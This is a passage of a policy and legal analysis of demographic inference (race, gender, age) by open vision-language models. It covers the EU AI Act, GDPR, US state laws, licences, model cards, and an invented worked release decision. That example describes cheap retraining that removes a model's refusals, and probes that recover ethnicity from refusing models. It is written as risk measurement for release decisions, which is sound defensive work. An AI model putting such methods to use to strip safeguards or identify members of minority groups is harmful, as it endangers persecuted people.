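The AI Act also has a high-risk category for systems that are allowed but subject to extra duties. Annex III places biometric categorisation by "sensitive or protected attributes" in this category. Suppliers must meet requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight, and professional users must follow the instructions and supervise the system. The European Commission says most systems exempted from a ban will be high-risk.

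It is unclear whether the Annex covers age and gender. The Commission describes the category by referring to the GDPR's list of sensitive data, which includes neither. But EU law prohibits employment discrimination by age and sex, so both could count as "protected attributes" in the Annex.

The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the planned standards had appeared by then. The dates that matter for demographic inference are now:

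- **2 February 2025:** the ban in Article 5(1)(g) took effect.
- **2 August 2026:** professional users had to start informing people exposed to a biometric categorisation system, with an exception for some police uses. This duty covers age and gender too.
- **2 December 2027:** the high-risk rules will start to apply to biometric categorisation. The original date was 2 August 2026.
- **2 August 2030:** suppliers and users of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by this date.

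If a high-risk system is lawfully on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only after a significant change to its design. The European Union explains that one unit on the market before that date exempts later units of the same design. An open system released before then could therefore keep circulating unchanged, although the ban would still apply to it.

### Whether releasing a general model breaks the ban

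Article 5 bans certain AI systems, but CLIP and LLaVA are models. Under the Act, a model becomes part of a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. Downloadable weights alone are therefore probably not a biometric categorisation system. A public demonstration page that lets visitors upload photographs is a system, so its developer cannot rely on this distinction.

Releasing the weights free of charge does not avoid the ban either. The Act's definition of making a product available includes free supply in the course of a commercial activity, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Commission counts direct downloads as a means of supply. A company that gives away weights to attract customers would probably meet this definition, while a university laboratory might not. The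 Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover systems banned by Article 5.

Whether a model counts as a biometric categorisation system depends mainly on its intended purpose. The Act defines such a system as one "for the purpose of" assigning people to categories, and it defines intended purpose by the provider's own instructions, advertising and technical documents. A general model offered for describing pictures does not have this purpose, but a version that someone has trained on FairFace and advertises as an ethnicity classifier does.

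The European Commission expects somewhat more from suppliers. It argues that they should add feasible and proportionate safeguards, and should not release general-purpose systems that are reasonably likely to be used directly in a banned way. It accepts that a supplier may have few technical ways to prevent uses that are banned only for a specific purpose, including those covered by Article 5(1)(g). The supplier's main options are then to forbid the banned use in its terms, give suitable instructions and respond to reports of misuse.

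The 2026 amendments also suggest that the mere ability to infer race does not bring a system under Article 5(1)(g). They ban systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A system not intended for such material is still covered if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the safeguards are inadequate. Article 5(1)(g) contains no such test. The argument is not conclusive, because lawmakers wrote the test to limit the new bans, not to extend them.

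A company can therefore probably release a general model in the EU without breaking Article 5(1)(g), provided it does not promote the model for inferring the listed characteristics. The risk is greater if the company presents race classification as a feature in the model's documentation.

*Prohibited practices under the AI Act*, an article by lawyers in PYMNTS, argues that Article 5 applies to any entity that places a banned system on the market, whether or not it developed the system. That could include websites that host other people's models. But "placing on the market" means the first supply in the EU, so a site that copies a system already available there may not be covered. The Act also keeps the EU's liability rules for online intermediaries, which generally protect a host unless it learns of illegal content and fails to act.

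#### Who the ban reaches after a download

The ban on use applies to a downloaded copy whatever its licence permits. The European Commission says it covers any misuse that amounts to a banned practice, even if the supplier could not have foreseen it. A landlord who used an open model to sort applicants by race would personally break the ban. A company that built its own race classifier from downloaded weights would also be putting a banned system into service.

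The Act exempts individuals from the duties of users when their activity is purely personal and non-professional, so someone who ran a model at home on a relative's dating photographs might escape the ban. The exemption would not cover a blackmailer, because the Commission does not regard criminal activities as purely personal. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and it does not govern police use of a model in China.

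### Inferred data under the GDPR

The GDPR applies to the "controller", the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. For a downloaded model, the controller is normally the user rather than the developer, who is still responsible for personal data in the training set. Article 9 prohibits processing data "revealing" racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership, as well as data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Exceptions include explicit consent.

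The Court of Justice has interpreted these categories broadly enough to include inferences. In case C-184/20 (2022), a Lithuanian authority published declarations of interests online. Some named the declarant's spouse or partner, so readers could infer the declarant's sexual orientation. The Court held that publishing such information counts as processing sensitive data, even though the orientation was not stated directly.

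The Court went further in *Meta Platforms*, C-252/21 (2023). As the Future of Privacy Forum summarises it, processing that allows sensitive information to be revealed is itself processing of sensitive data. The Court added that it does not matter whether the information is correct or whether the company meant to obtain it, so a user cannot defend an inference by arguing that the model is often wrong.

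Read literally, Article 9 could make almost every portrait sensitive data, because a face can suggest someone's ethnic origin. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, took a narrower view in its 2019 guidelines on video devices. It considered footage sensitive when someone processes it to deduce sensitive facts, not merely because those facts might be visible. On that view, Article 9 covers asking a model for the race of a person in a photograph, but not simply storing the photograph.

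Article 9 does not cover age and gender, but they are personal data when linked to an identifiable person. The controller needs a legal basis to infer them and must normally inform the person.

The GDPR and the AI Act can conflict. Under the GDPR, a company may be allowed to infer someone's ethnic origin with their explicit consent, but the ban in Article 5(1)(g) of the AI Act has no exception for consent. The AI Act also provides that it does not affect the GDPR. The Future of Privacy Forum asks for official guidance on such cases. Until regulators provide it, a company that relies on consent alone takes a serious legal risk.

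#### Using sensitive data to detect bias

The 2026 amendments widened the legal basis for bias audits. The new Article 4a lets suppliers and professional users of AI systems process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases. Previously, the Act provided this basis only to suppliers of high-risk systems.

A company relying on Article 4a must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not work. It must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias, and it may not give other parties access to the data. It therefore could not share individual race labels with outside researchers, although such labels from the LAION-400M audit are available to them on request.

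### Two American state laws

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires private entities to obtain written consent before they collect a "scan of hand or face geometry". Its definition of a biometric identifier excludes photographs and "demographic data", so a label such as "Asian" doesn't qualify, but the process that produced the label may have involved a face scan. Whether the law covers that process depends partly on whether the data can identify someone. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that Meta's numerical representations of faces fell outside the law because they could not identify anyone. CLIP can recognise some celebrities, so its embeddings might be treated differently.

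The Illinois law applies to a company that runs a downloaded model, but not to state or local government. People can sue under it themselves, which makes it easier to enforce than a law that depends on a regulator.

Colorado's privacy rules define "sensitive data inferences" as conclusions a business draws from personal data to indicate someone's racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health, sexual orientation or citizenship, among other things. Businesses generally need consent to draw them. The rules do not treat an adult's age or gender as sensitive, and most small businesses fall below the law's size thresholds. Like the GDPR, the rules apply to the business making the inference, whether the model was downloaded or hosted.

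### Licences and terms of service

The licences of many open vision models do not restrict demographic inference. Alibaba released Qwen3-VL under Apache 2.0, and the InternVL3 project uses the MIT licence. Both licences let people use, modify and redistribute the software for any purpose, provided they keep the required notices.

OpenAI published CLIP under the MIT licence, but the model card describes surveillance and face recognition as "always out-of-scope". OpenAI's warning is not a condition of the licence, so someone who ignored it would not breach the licence, although they might break a law.

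Meta's use policy for Llama 4 forbids people to infer private or sensitive information about individuals, including "demographic information", unless they have the legal right to do so. It also forbids them to remove safety measures. Meta does not license the model's image functions to companies based in the EU or individuals living there, though they may use products that others have built with the model.

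The Llama policy therefore covers age and gender, which Article 5(1)(g) does not. But it mainly forbids what the law already forbids, so it adds little where the law allows the inference. Meta can also act only on violations it discovers, and it cannot see what people do with the model on their own computers. A person whose race is inferred from a photograph is not a party to the licence and usually cannot enforce it.

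Providers of hosted models can use technical controls alongside similar terms. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers from classifying individuals by personal traits or biometric data, including by "inferring sensitive attributes". They do not define "sensitive", so it is unclear whether they cover a request for someone's apparent gender. The policies do not apply to another company's open model.

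#### Withdrawn functions at Google and Microsoft

In February 2020 Google replaced the labels "man" and "woman" with "person" in Cloud Vision, its hosted image recognition service. Google told developers that it could not infer gender from appearance and wanted to avoid unfair bias.

Similarly, in June 2022 Microsoft stopped offering predictions of age, gender and several other attributes to new customers of its Azure Face service. It gave existing customers until 30 June 2023 to stop using them.

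Both companies could do this because the software ran on their own servers. The developer of an open model cannot remove a function from copies that people have already downloaded. The developer may also be unable to cancel the licence. Apache 2.0, for example, grants an irrevocable copyright licence to people who comply with its terms.

The AI Act distinguishes "withdrawal", which prevents further supply, from "recall", which means getting a system back or disabling it (Osborne Clarke reproduces both definitions). An authority could order a website to stop offering a model, but a recall would require finding every copy. Laws that apply to users are therefore more useful against copies already downloaded than any measure aimed at the developer.

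### One set of photographs and three users

Suppose a shop in an EU country has 2,000 photographs of customers from its entrance camera. After a robbery, the police lawfully obtain copies. A university researcher also receives copies, under a valid agreement, to study whether the shop's security software works equally well for everyone. All three use the same open model, and its Apache 2.0 licence does not stop any of them.

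**The shop** wants to choose advertisements by apparent age and gender. Article 5(1)(g) does not ban this, but the shop must inform customers and have a legal basis under the GDPR. From December 2027 it may also have to meet the duties for high-risk systems, depending on how authorities interpret "protected attributes". If it asks the model for each customer's race, it breaks the ban. Keeping only the totals and deleting the individual labels would probably not avoid the ban, given the Commission's view of attribute estimation.

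Suppose the police have a witness who described a robber as a tall man in a red coat. Searching for the coat is not biometric categorisation, and neither gender nor height is on the banned list. The law is less clear if the witness also mentioned the robber's race. The exception in Article 5(1)(g) for "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement" could allow a search by race if read literally, but the European Commission's examples for police mention gender, age, hair colour and scars, not race.

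The police must also follow the EU's Law Enforcement Directive, which replaces the GDPR for criminal investigations. It allows them to process sensitive data only when strictly necessary, and prohibits profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of such data. A search for one suspect might meet these conditions, but using the same photographs to list every customer from an ethnic minority almost certainly would not.

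The researcher wants to label all the photographs by perceived race and compare the security software's error rates. This fits the exception for labelling a lawfully acquired dataset, which is a safer basis than the AI Act's separate exemption for systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A general model downloaded from a company may not qualify as "specifically developed" for that purpose.

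The researcher still needs a ground under the GDPR for processing data on ethnic origin, such as explicit consent or a national law that permits the research. If the researcher later gave the shop the individual labels for advertising, neither the research purpose nor the labelling exception would justify that use.

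## Deciding whether to measure, suppress or document

The law limits what users may do with a downloaded model, but the developer has a lot of freedom over what to release and what to publish about it. The developer can combine measurement, suppression and documentation differently for each attribute. Measurement should usually come first, because nobody can judge whether suppression worked or write a useful warning without test results. The developer can decide separately whether to publish those results.

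### Publishing the measurements

Publication lets outsiders find out which people a model fails or endangers. When Agarwal and colleagues added words for animals and criminals to CLIP's labels, CLIP put about 14% of Black faces under a non-human label, compared with less than 8% in every other racial group. It put 16.5% of men and 9.8% of women under a crime-related label. An average accuracy score would have hidden these differences. Users who know about them can choose their labels more carefully.

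A public score can also help someone who wants to sort photographs by ethnicity choose the best model. How much it helps depends on the group. For gender and broad racial categories, anyone can run several open models on FairFace and compare them, so withholding scores protects almost nobody. But a misuser may have no labelled faces of a small minority to test with, and a published score would then give them information that is hard to get otherwise.

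Measuring demographic inference can also encourage developers to improve it. FaceXBench counts accuracy on age, gender and race as success, and Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel used it to judge whether training on faces had improved their models. Agarwal and colleagues warn that calling a model "better" just because it scores higher is inaccurate and potentially dangerous. Developers can weaken this incentive by listing demographic accuracy among a model's risks instead of its achievements, next to the score of an older open model.

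A precise number can also make a doubtful category look well defined. In *Rethinking Visual Privacy*, Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 17 people which of 22 kinds of private information they could infer from 65 photographs. The two or three people who judged each photograph agreed more than 90% of the time on items such as medical and financial information, but only 55% to 68% of the time on subjective ones such as race or ethnicity. The sample was small, but people disagreed even on whether a photograph revealed someone's ethnicity, without having to say which ethnicity it was. A developer who publishes an accuracy score for ethnicity should therefore also state who assigned the labels and how often those people disagreed.

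#### Ways to publish less

A developer can test privately and share the results only with regulators or selected researchers. This keeps the results from misusers but also from the people at risk, and the developer could choose a flattering test without anyone noticing. An independent laboratory could reduce this problem by repeating the test and publicly confirming the main finding.

Coarse reporting, which gives a range instead of an exact score, makes it harder to rank similar models, but it can hide differences that matter. Suppose two models each recognise 90% of a minority that makes up 1% of the population, and the developer reports only that both wrongly flag "5% or less" of everyone else. If the true rate is 1% for one model and 5% for the other, about 48% of the people flagged by the first belong to the minority, compared with only about 15% of those flagged by the second.

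The third option is to omit tests of fine-grained ethnicity. This avoids collecting labelled faces of a persecuted group, which could help someone train a classifier if the data leaked. But omitting the tests doesn't change what the model can do, and the developer would release the model without knowing the risk to the people who most need protection. Outside researchers would also have no results to check.

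A reasonable default is for the developer to publish full results for gender, age and broad racial categories, but to test privately, with the help of consenting adults, how well the model identifies members of threatened minorities. For those minorities, the developer would publish only whether the new model does clearly better than the best older open model.

One way to decide which attributes to test first is to use the ranking by Tsaprazlis and colleagues, which sorts private information into four levels of severity. Ethnic origin, religion and sexual orientation are in the second-highest level. Age and gender are one level lower because they mostly become harmful in combination with other facts. For example, a postal code, date of birth and gender together can identify 87% of Americans. In their scoring system, one attribute from a higher level outweighs all the attributes from lower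 levels combined. That is too rigid for some scenarios, because age matters most if the concern is a user looking for children.

### Who bears the cost of suppression

Because suppression mainly stops casual misuse and accidental disclosure, it may burden auditors more than determined misusers. A determined misuser can retrain the model to undo the suppression, even if that changes other behaviour, but an auditor checking the released model for bias can't rely on a retrained copy, because retraining may change the behaviour they want to study. Blind users and media researchers often lack the skills or time to retrain a model.

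Suppression is easiest to justify when legitimate users have little need for what it removes, such as irrelevant mentions of race in captions or the ability to recognise members of a small persecuted group.

### Documentation and its readers

Documentation helps people who want to use a model responsibly. A hospital can learn that its image-description software may reveal patients' ethnicity, and a regulator can compare a developer's statements with its own tests. Developers can also improve documentation after release, and unlike a change to the weights, an update helps people who already have a copy of the model. Microsoft (2025), for example, last updated a summary of the training data for Phi-4-multimodal-instruct on 10 December 2025, ten months after releasing the model.

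But documentation can't stop people who ignore it. The usual form is a model card, a page that describes a model's intended uses, tests and limitations. OpenAI's *Model Card* for CLIP lists every deployed use as out of scope, commercial or not. Hugging Face, the website that hosts the card, has counted 6.4 million downloads of one version of CLIP in a single month. Many of these may be research or automated downloads, so the figure doesn't show how many people ignored the warning.

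### What model cards contain

CLIP dates from January 2021, but its card covers demographic inference in more detail than the cards of five newer models. Microsoft's *Phi-4-multimodal-instruct* describes a model from February 2025, and its *Phi-4-Reasoning-Vision-15B* (2026) describes one from 4 March 2026. Alibaba's Qwen team has a card for Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that Roboflow dates to October 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* cites a technical report from July 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* covers a model released on 16 July 2026, according to NVIDIA (2026).

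| Model | Demographic inference tests | Uses ruled out or discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Gender, race and age on FairFace | All deployed uses; surveillance and face recognition "always" |
| Phi-4-multimodal | None from images; a warning about voices | Not intended for inferring six sensitive traits from biometric data |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None described | None |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Vision | None | Decisions on housing, jobs or credit without further checks; medical, legal and financial advice |
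| Gemma 4 31B | None | No specific ban; general advice to follow privacy rules |
| Kimi K3 | None | None in the card, which refers to a separate licence |

OpenAI reports that CLIP's accuracy in classifying gender ranged across racial groups from 96.5% for White faces to 98.4% for Middle Eastern ones. Average accuracy was about 93% for race and 63% for age. OpenAI says it ran these tests to evaluate performance across people and reveal risks, not to show "endorsement/enthusiasm" for such tasks.

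The card doesn't specify whether these scores came from zero-shot classification or a probe. That matters because Radford and colleagues' probe matched far more of the race labels on White faces than zero-shot classification did. The card's 93% is close to the probe's score, so a reader could easily overestimate what someone can learn by typing captions. The card also omits race classification accuracy for each group and the fact that observers assigned FairFace's labels.

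Microsoft warns in its 2025 card that the model may try to infer gender, country of origin and other traits from a voice when asked. It also states that it did not design or intend the model for biometric categorisation by race, sexual orientation or the other characteristics in the EU AI Act's ban. This wording could help Microsoft argue that the ban does not cover the model's intended purpose, but a deployer can't learn from it how well the model infers race from a face.

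The same card recommends a system message, a standing instruction from the application to the model, as an easy way to reduce such inferences. Anyone who runs the weights can leave that message out. Microsoft's 2026 card drops the passage on biometric categorisation, perhaps because the newer model doesn't accept audio. It reports a 4.5% defect rate in automated image-to-text safety tests, but the harmful content it names is material such as hate speech, violence and sexual content. Both cards state that nothing in them restricts the model's permissive MIT licence.

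Google DeepMind lists five areas of safety policy: child sexual abuse, dangerous content, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. It reports "minimal policy violations" without giving a rate. A model could pass tests in all five areas and still name the race of everyone it is shown. In Kim and colleagues' PRISM benchmark, an older Gemma model with 4 billion parameters did not refuse any direct questions about race.

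In its model card, Qwen promotes the model's ability to "recognize everything", including celebrities, and includes no section on limitations, intended uses or safety. Moonshot AI's card lists scores on ten vision benchmarks, none specifically about demographic inference, and also has no safety section. Technical reports may contain further tests, but deployers often see the model card first.

Both companies have since released newer open models, as TechNode reports in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) and *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). The two older cards therefore show only what the companies published with those models, which may not reflect their current practice.

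### A worked release decision

In this invented example, a company has trained a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters and wants to publish the weights. It worries that someone will use the model to search old photographs for members of an ethnic group. Groups A, B and C are large, and free classifiers already recognise them. Group D is a persecuted minority that makes up 1% of the population, and no classifier for it exists.

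The company tests the model on 1,000 photographs from each group. The people shown are adults who agreed to the test and reported their own group. The testers take these steps:

1. They ask the model directly for each person's group and count refusals.
2. They train a probe on separate labelled photographs from all four groups.
3. They spend $40 retraining a copy to stop refusing. They use only pictures of groups A, B and C, because a misuser may have no labelled faces of group D.
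4. They retrain the best older open model in the same way and test it as a baseline.

The table gives the results in per cent. The last three columns show the share of each group's members that the method identified.

| Group | Refusal rate | Correct when it answers | Probe | Retrained copy | Retrained older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 90 | 93 | 91 | 90 |
| B | 90 | 88 | 91 | 89 | 88 |
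| C | 91 | 80 | 85 | 82 | 81 |
| D | 96 | 70 | 86 | 74 | 31 |

Testing the model only with direct questions understates the risk. When asked directly, it answers for only 40 of the 1,000 members of group D and is right about 28 of them, or 2.8% of the group. The retrained copy correctly identifies 74% of the group, even though it saw no labelled faces from that group during retraining.

For groups A, B and C, the new model is only one point better than the older one, so releasing it would add little risk. For group D, it finds more than twice as many people. Suppose the retrained copy wrongly labels 2% of everyone else as group D, and the retrained older model 3%. In an archive of 100,000 portraits, 1,000 of them showing members of group D, the results would be:

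- **New model:** 740 members and 1,980 others flagged, for a precision of 27%.
- **Older model:** 310 members and 2,970 others flagged, for a precision of 9%.

Someone checking the flagged portraits by hand would have to look at about 4 for each member found with the new model, compared with 11 for the older one.

The company then tries two kinds of suppression. One trains the model to leave demographic details out of all descriptions. The other repeats the main training without pictures and captions that identify group D. All figures are percentages.

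| Measure | Original | Neutral descriptions | Data on group D removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group D found after the $40 retraining | 74 | 73 | 33 |
| Group D found after training on 500 labelled faces of group D | 88 | 88 | 82 |
| Descriptions that state perceived gender correctly | 90 | 5 | 90 |
| Descriptions that blind testers found adequate | 88 | 70 | 87 |

Neutral descriptions would make casual caption searches much harder, but they would barely hinder someone determined to misuse the model. They would also make the model much worse for blind users and nearly useless for counting men and women in the media.

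Removing the data on group D works better. After the $40 retraining, the filtered model finds 33% of the group, close to the older model's 31%. After training on the 500 labelled faces, it finds 82%. If the older model reaches 81% with the same training, a misuser who has such faces also gains almost nothing by using the filtered model instead.

This protection requires repeating the main training, which is expensive, so the company should try the filter on a small model first. Researchers also lose a tool for checking how often group D appears in the news, though the company could let selected researchers use the original model on its servers. The group's members may also get poorer descriptions of their own clothing and customs.

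On these results, the company should release the filtered model with documentation and keep the original weights private. Other findings would favour other choices:

| Finding | Choice it favours |
|---|---|
| The original finds only 33% of group D after retraining, about the same as the older model | Release with documentation |
| The original finds 74%, and filtering lowers this to 33% at little cost to users | Suppression first, then release |
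| Filtering lowers it only to 70%, or makes descriptions much worse | Restricted access through a hosted service or for selected researchers |
| The model finds 33% alone but 74% with an optional add-on trained on faces | Release without the add-on |

Restricted access reduces outside scrutiny and excludes people who need to keep their photographs on their own machines, but the company can still publish the weights later. When the evidence on a threatened group is uncertain, that option is a good reason to delay release until better tests are available.

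Withholding a component helps only if the ability depends on it. The company couldn't withhold the image encoder, because the model can't process any picture without it.

No calculation can determine how much added risk is acceptable. The company should set a limit before it sees the results, such as no more than five points above the older model for a threatened group. Otherwise it will be tempted to choose a limit that its model happens to meet.

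### A proposed model-card entry

The entry below, also invented, is for the filtered model in the example. It assumes that filtering left the results for groups A, B and C unchanged. It gives those results in full but leaves group D unnamed and reports only a comparison for it. The company also puts the prohibited uses in the licence, because a model card alone may not bind users.

| Item | Entry |
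|---|---|
| Attributes tested | Ethnic group from portraits, and perceived gender in descriptions. We did not test age, religion, health, political views or sexual orientation. |
| Label source | 4,000 consenting adults reported their own ethnic group. Three observers judged gender and disagreed on 4% of the pictures. |
| Error by group | After retraining to stop refusals, the model misses 9% of group A, 11% of group B and 18% of group C. Descriptions omit or misstate perceived gender for 10% of people. |
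| Threatened minority | We tested one minority privately. After the same retraining, the model identifies its members at a rate within two percentage points of the best older open model's. An independent laboratory confirmed this. |
| Refusal and capability | The model refuses about 91% of direct questions about groups A, B and C. A probe still identifies 85% to 93% of their members. Refusals do not show that the model lacks the information. |
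| Durability of suppression | Retraining that costs $40 removes the refusals. Filtering made the threatened minority harder to identify, but training on labelled faces largely reverses this. |
| Foreseeable misuse | Searching photo archives for members of an ethnic group, sorting applicants or customers by ethnicity, and combining guesses with names or places to identify someone. |
| Prohibited uses | Inferring a person's ethnic origin, religion, political views, health or sexual orientation in order to monitor, exclude, expose or harm them. The licence contains the same prohibition. Lawful bias audits that publish only group totals are allowed. |
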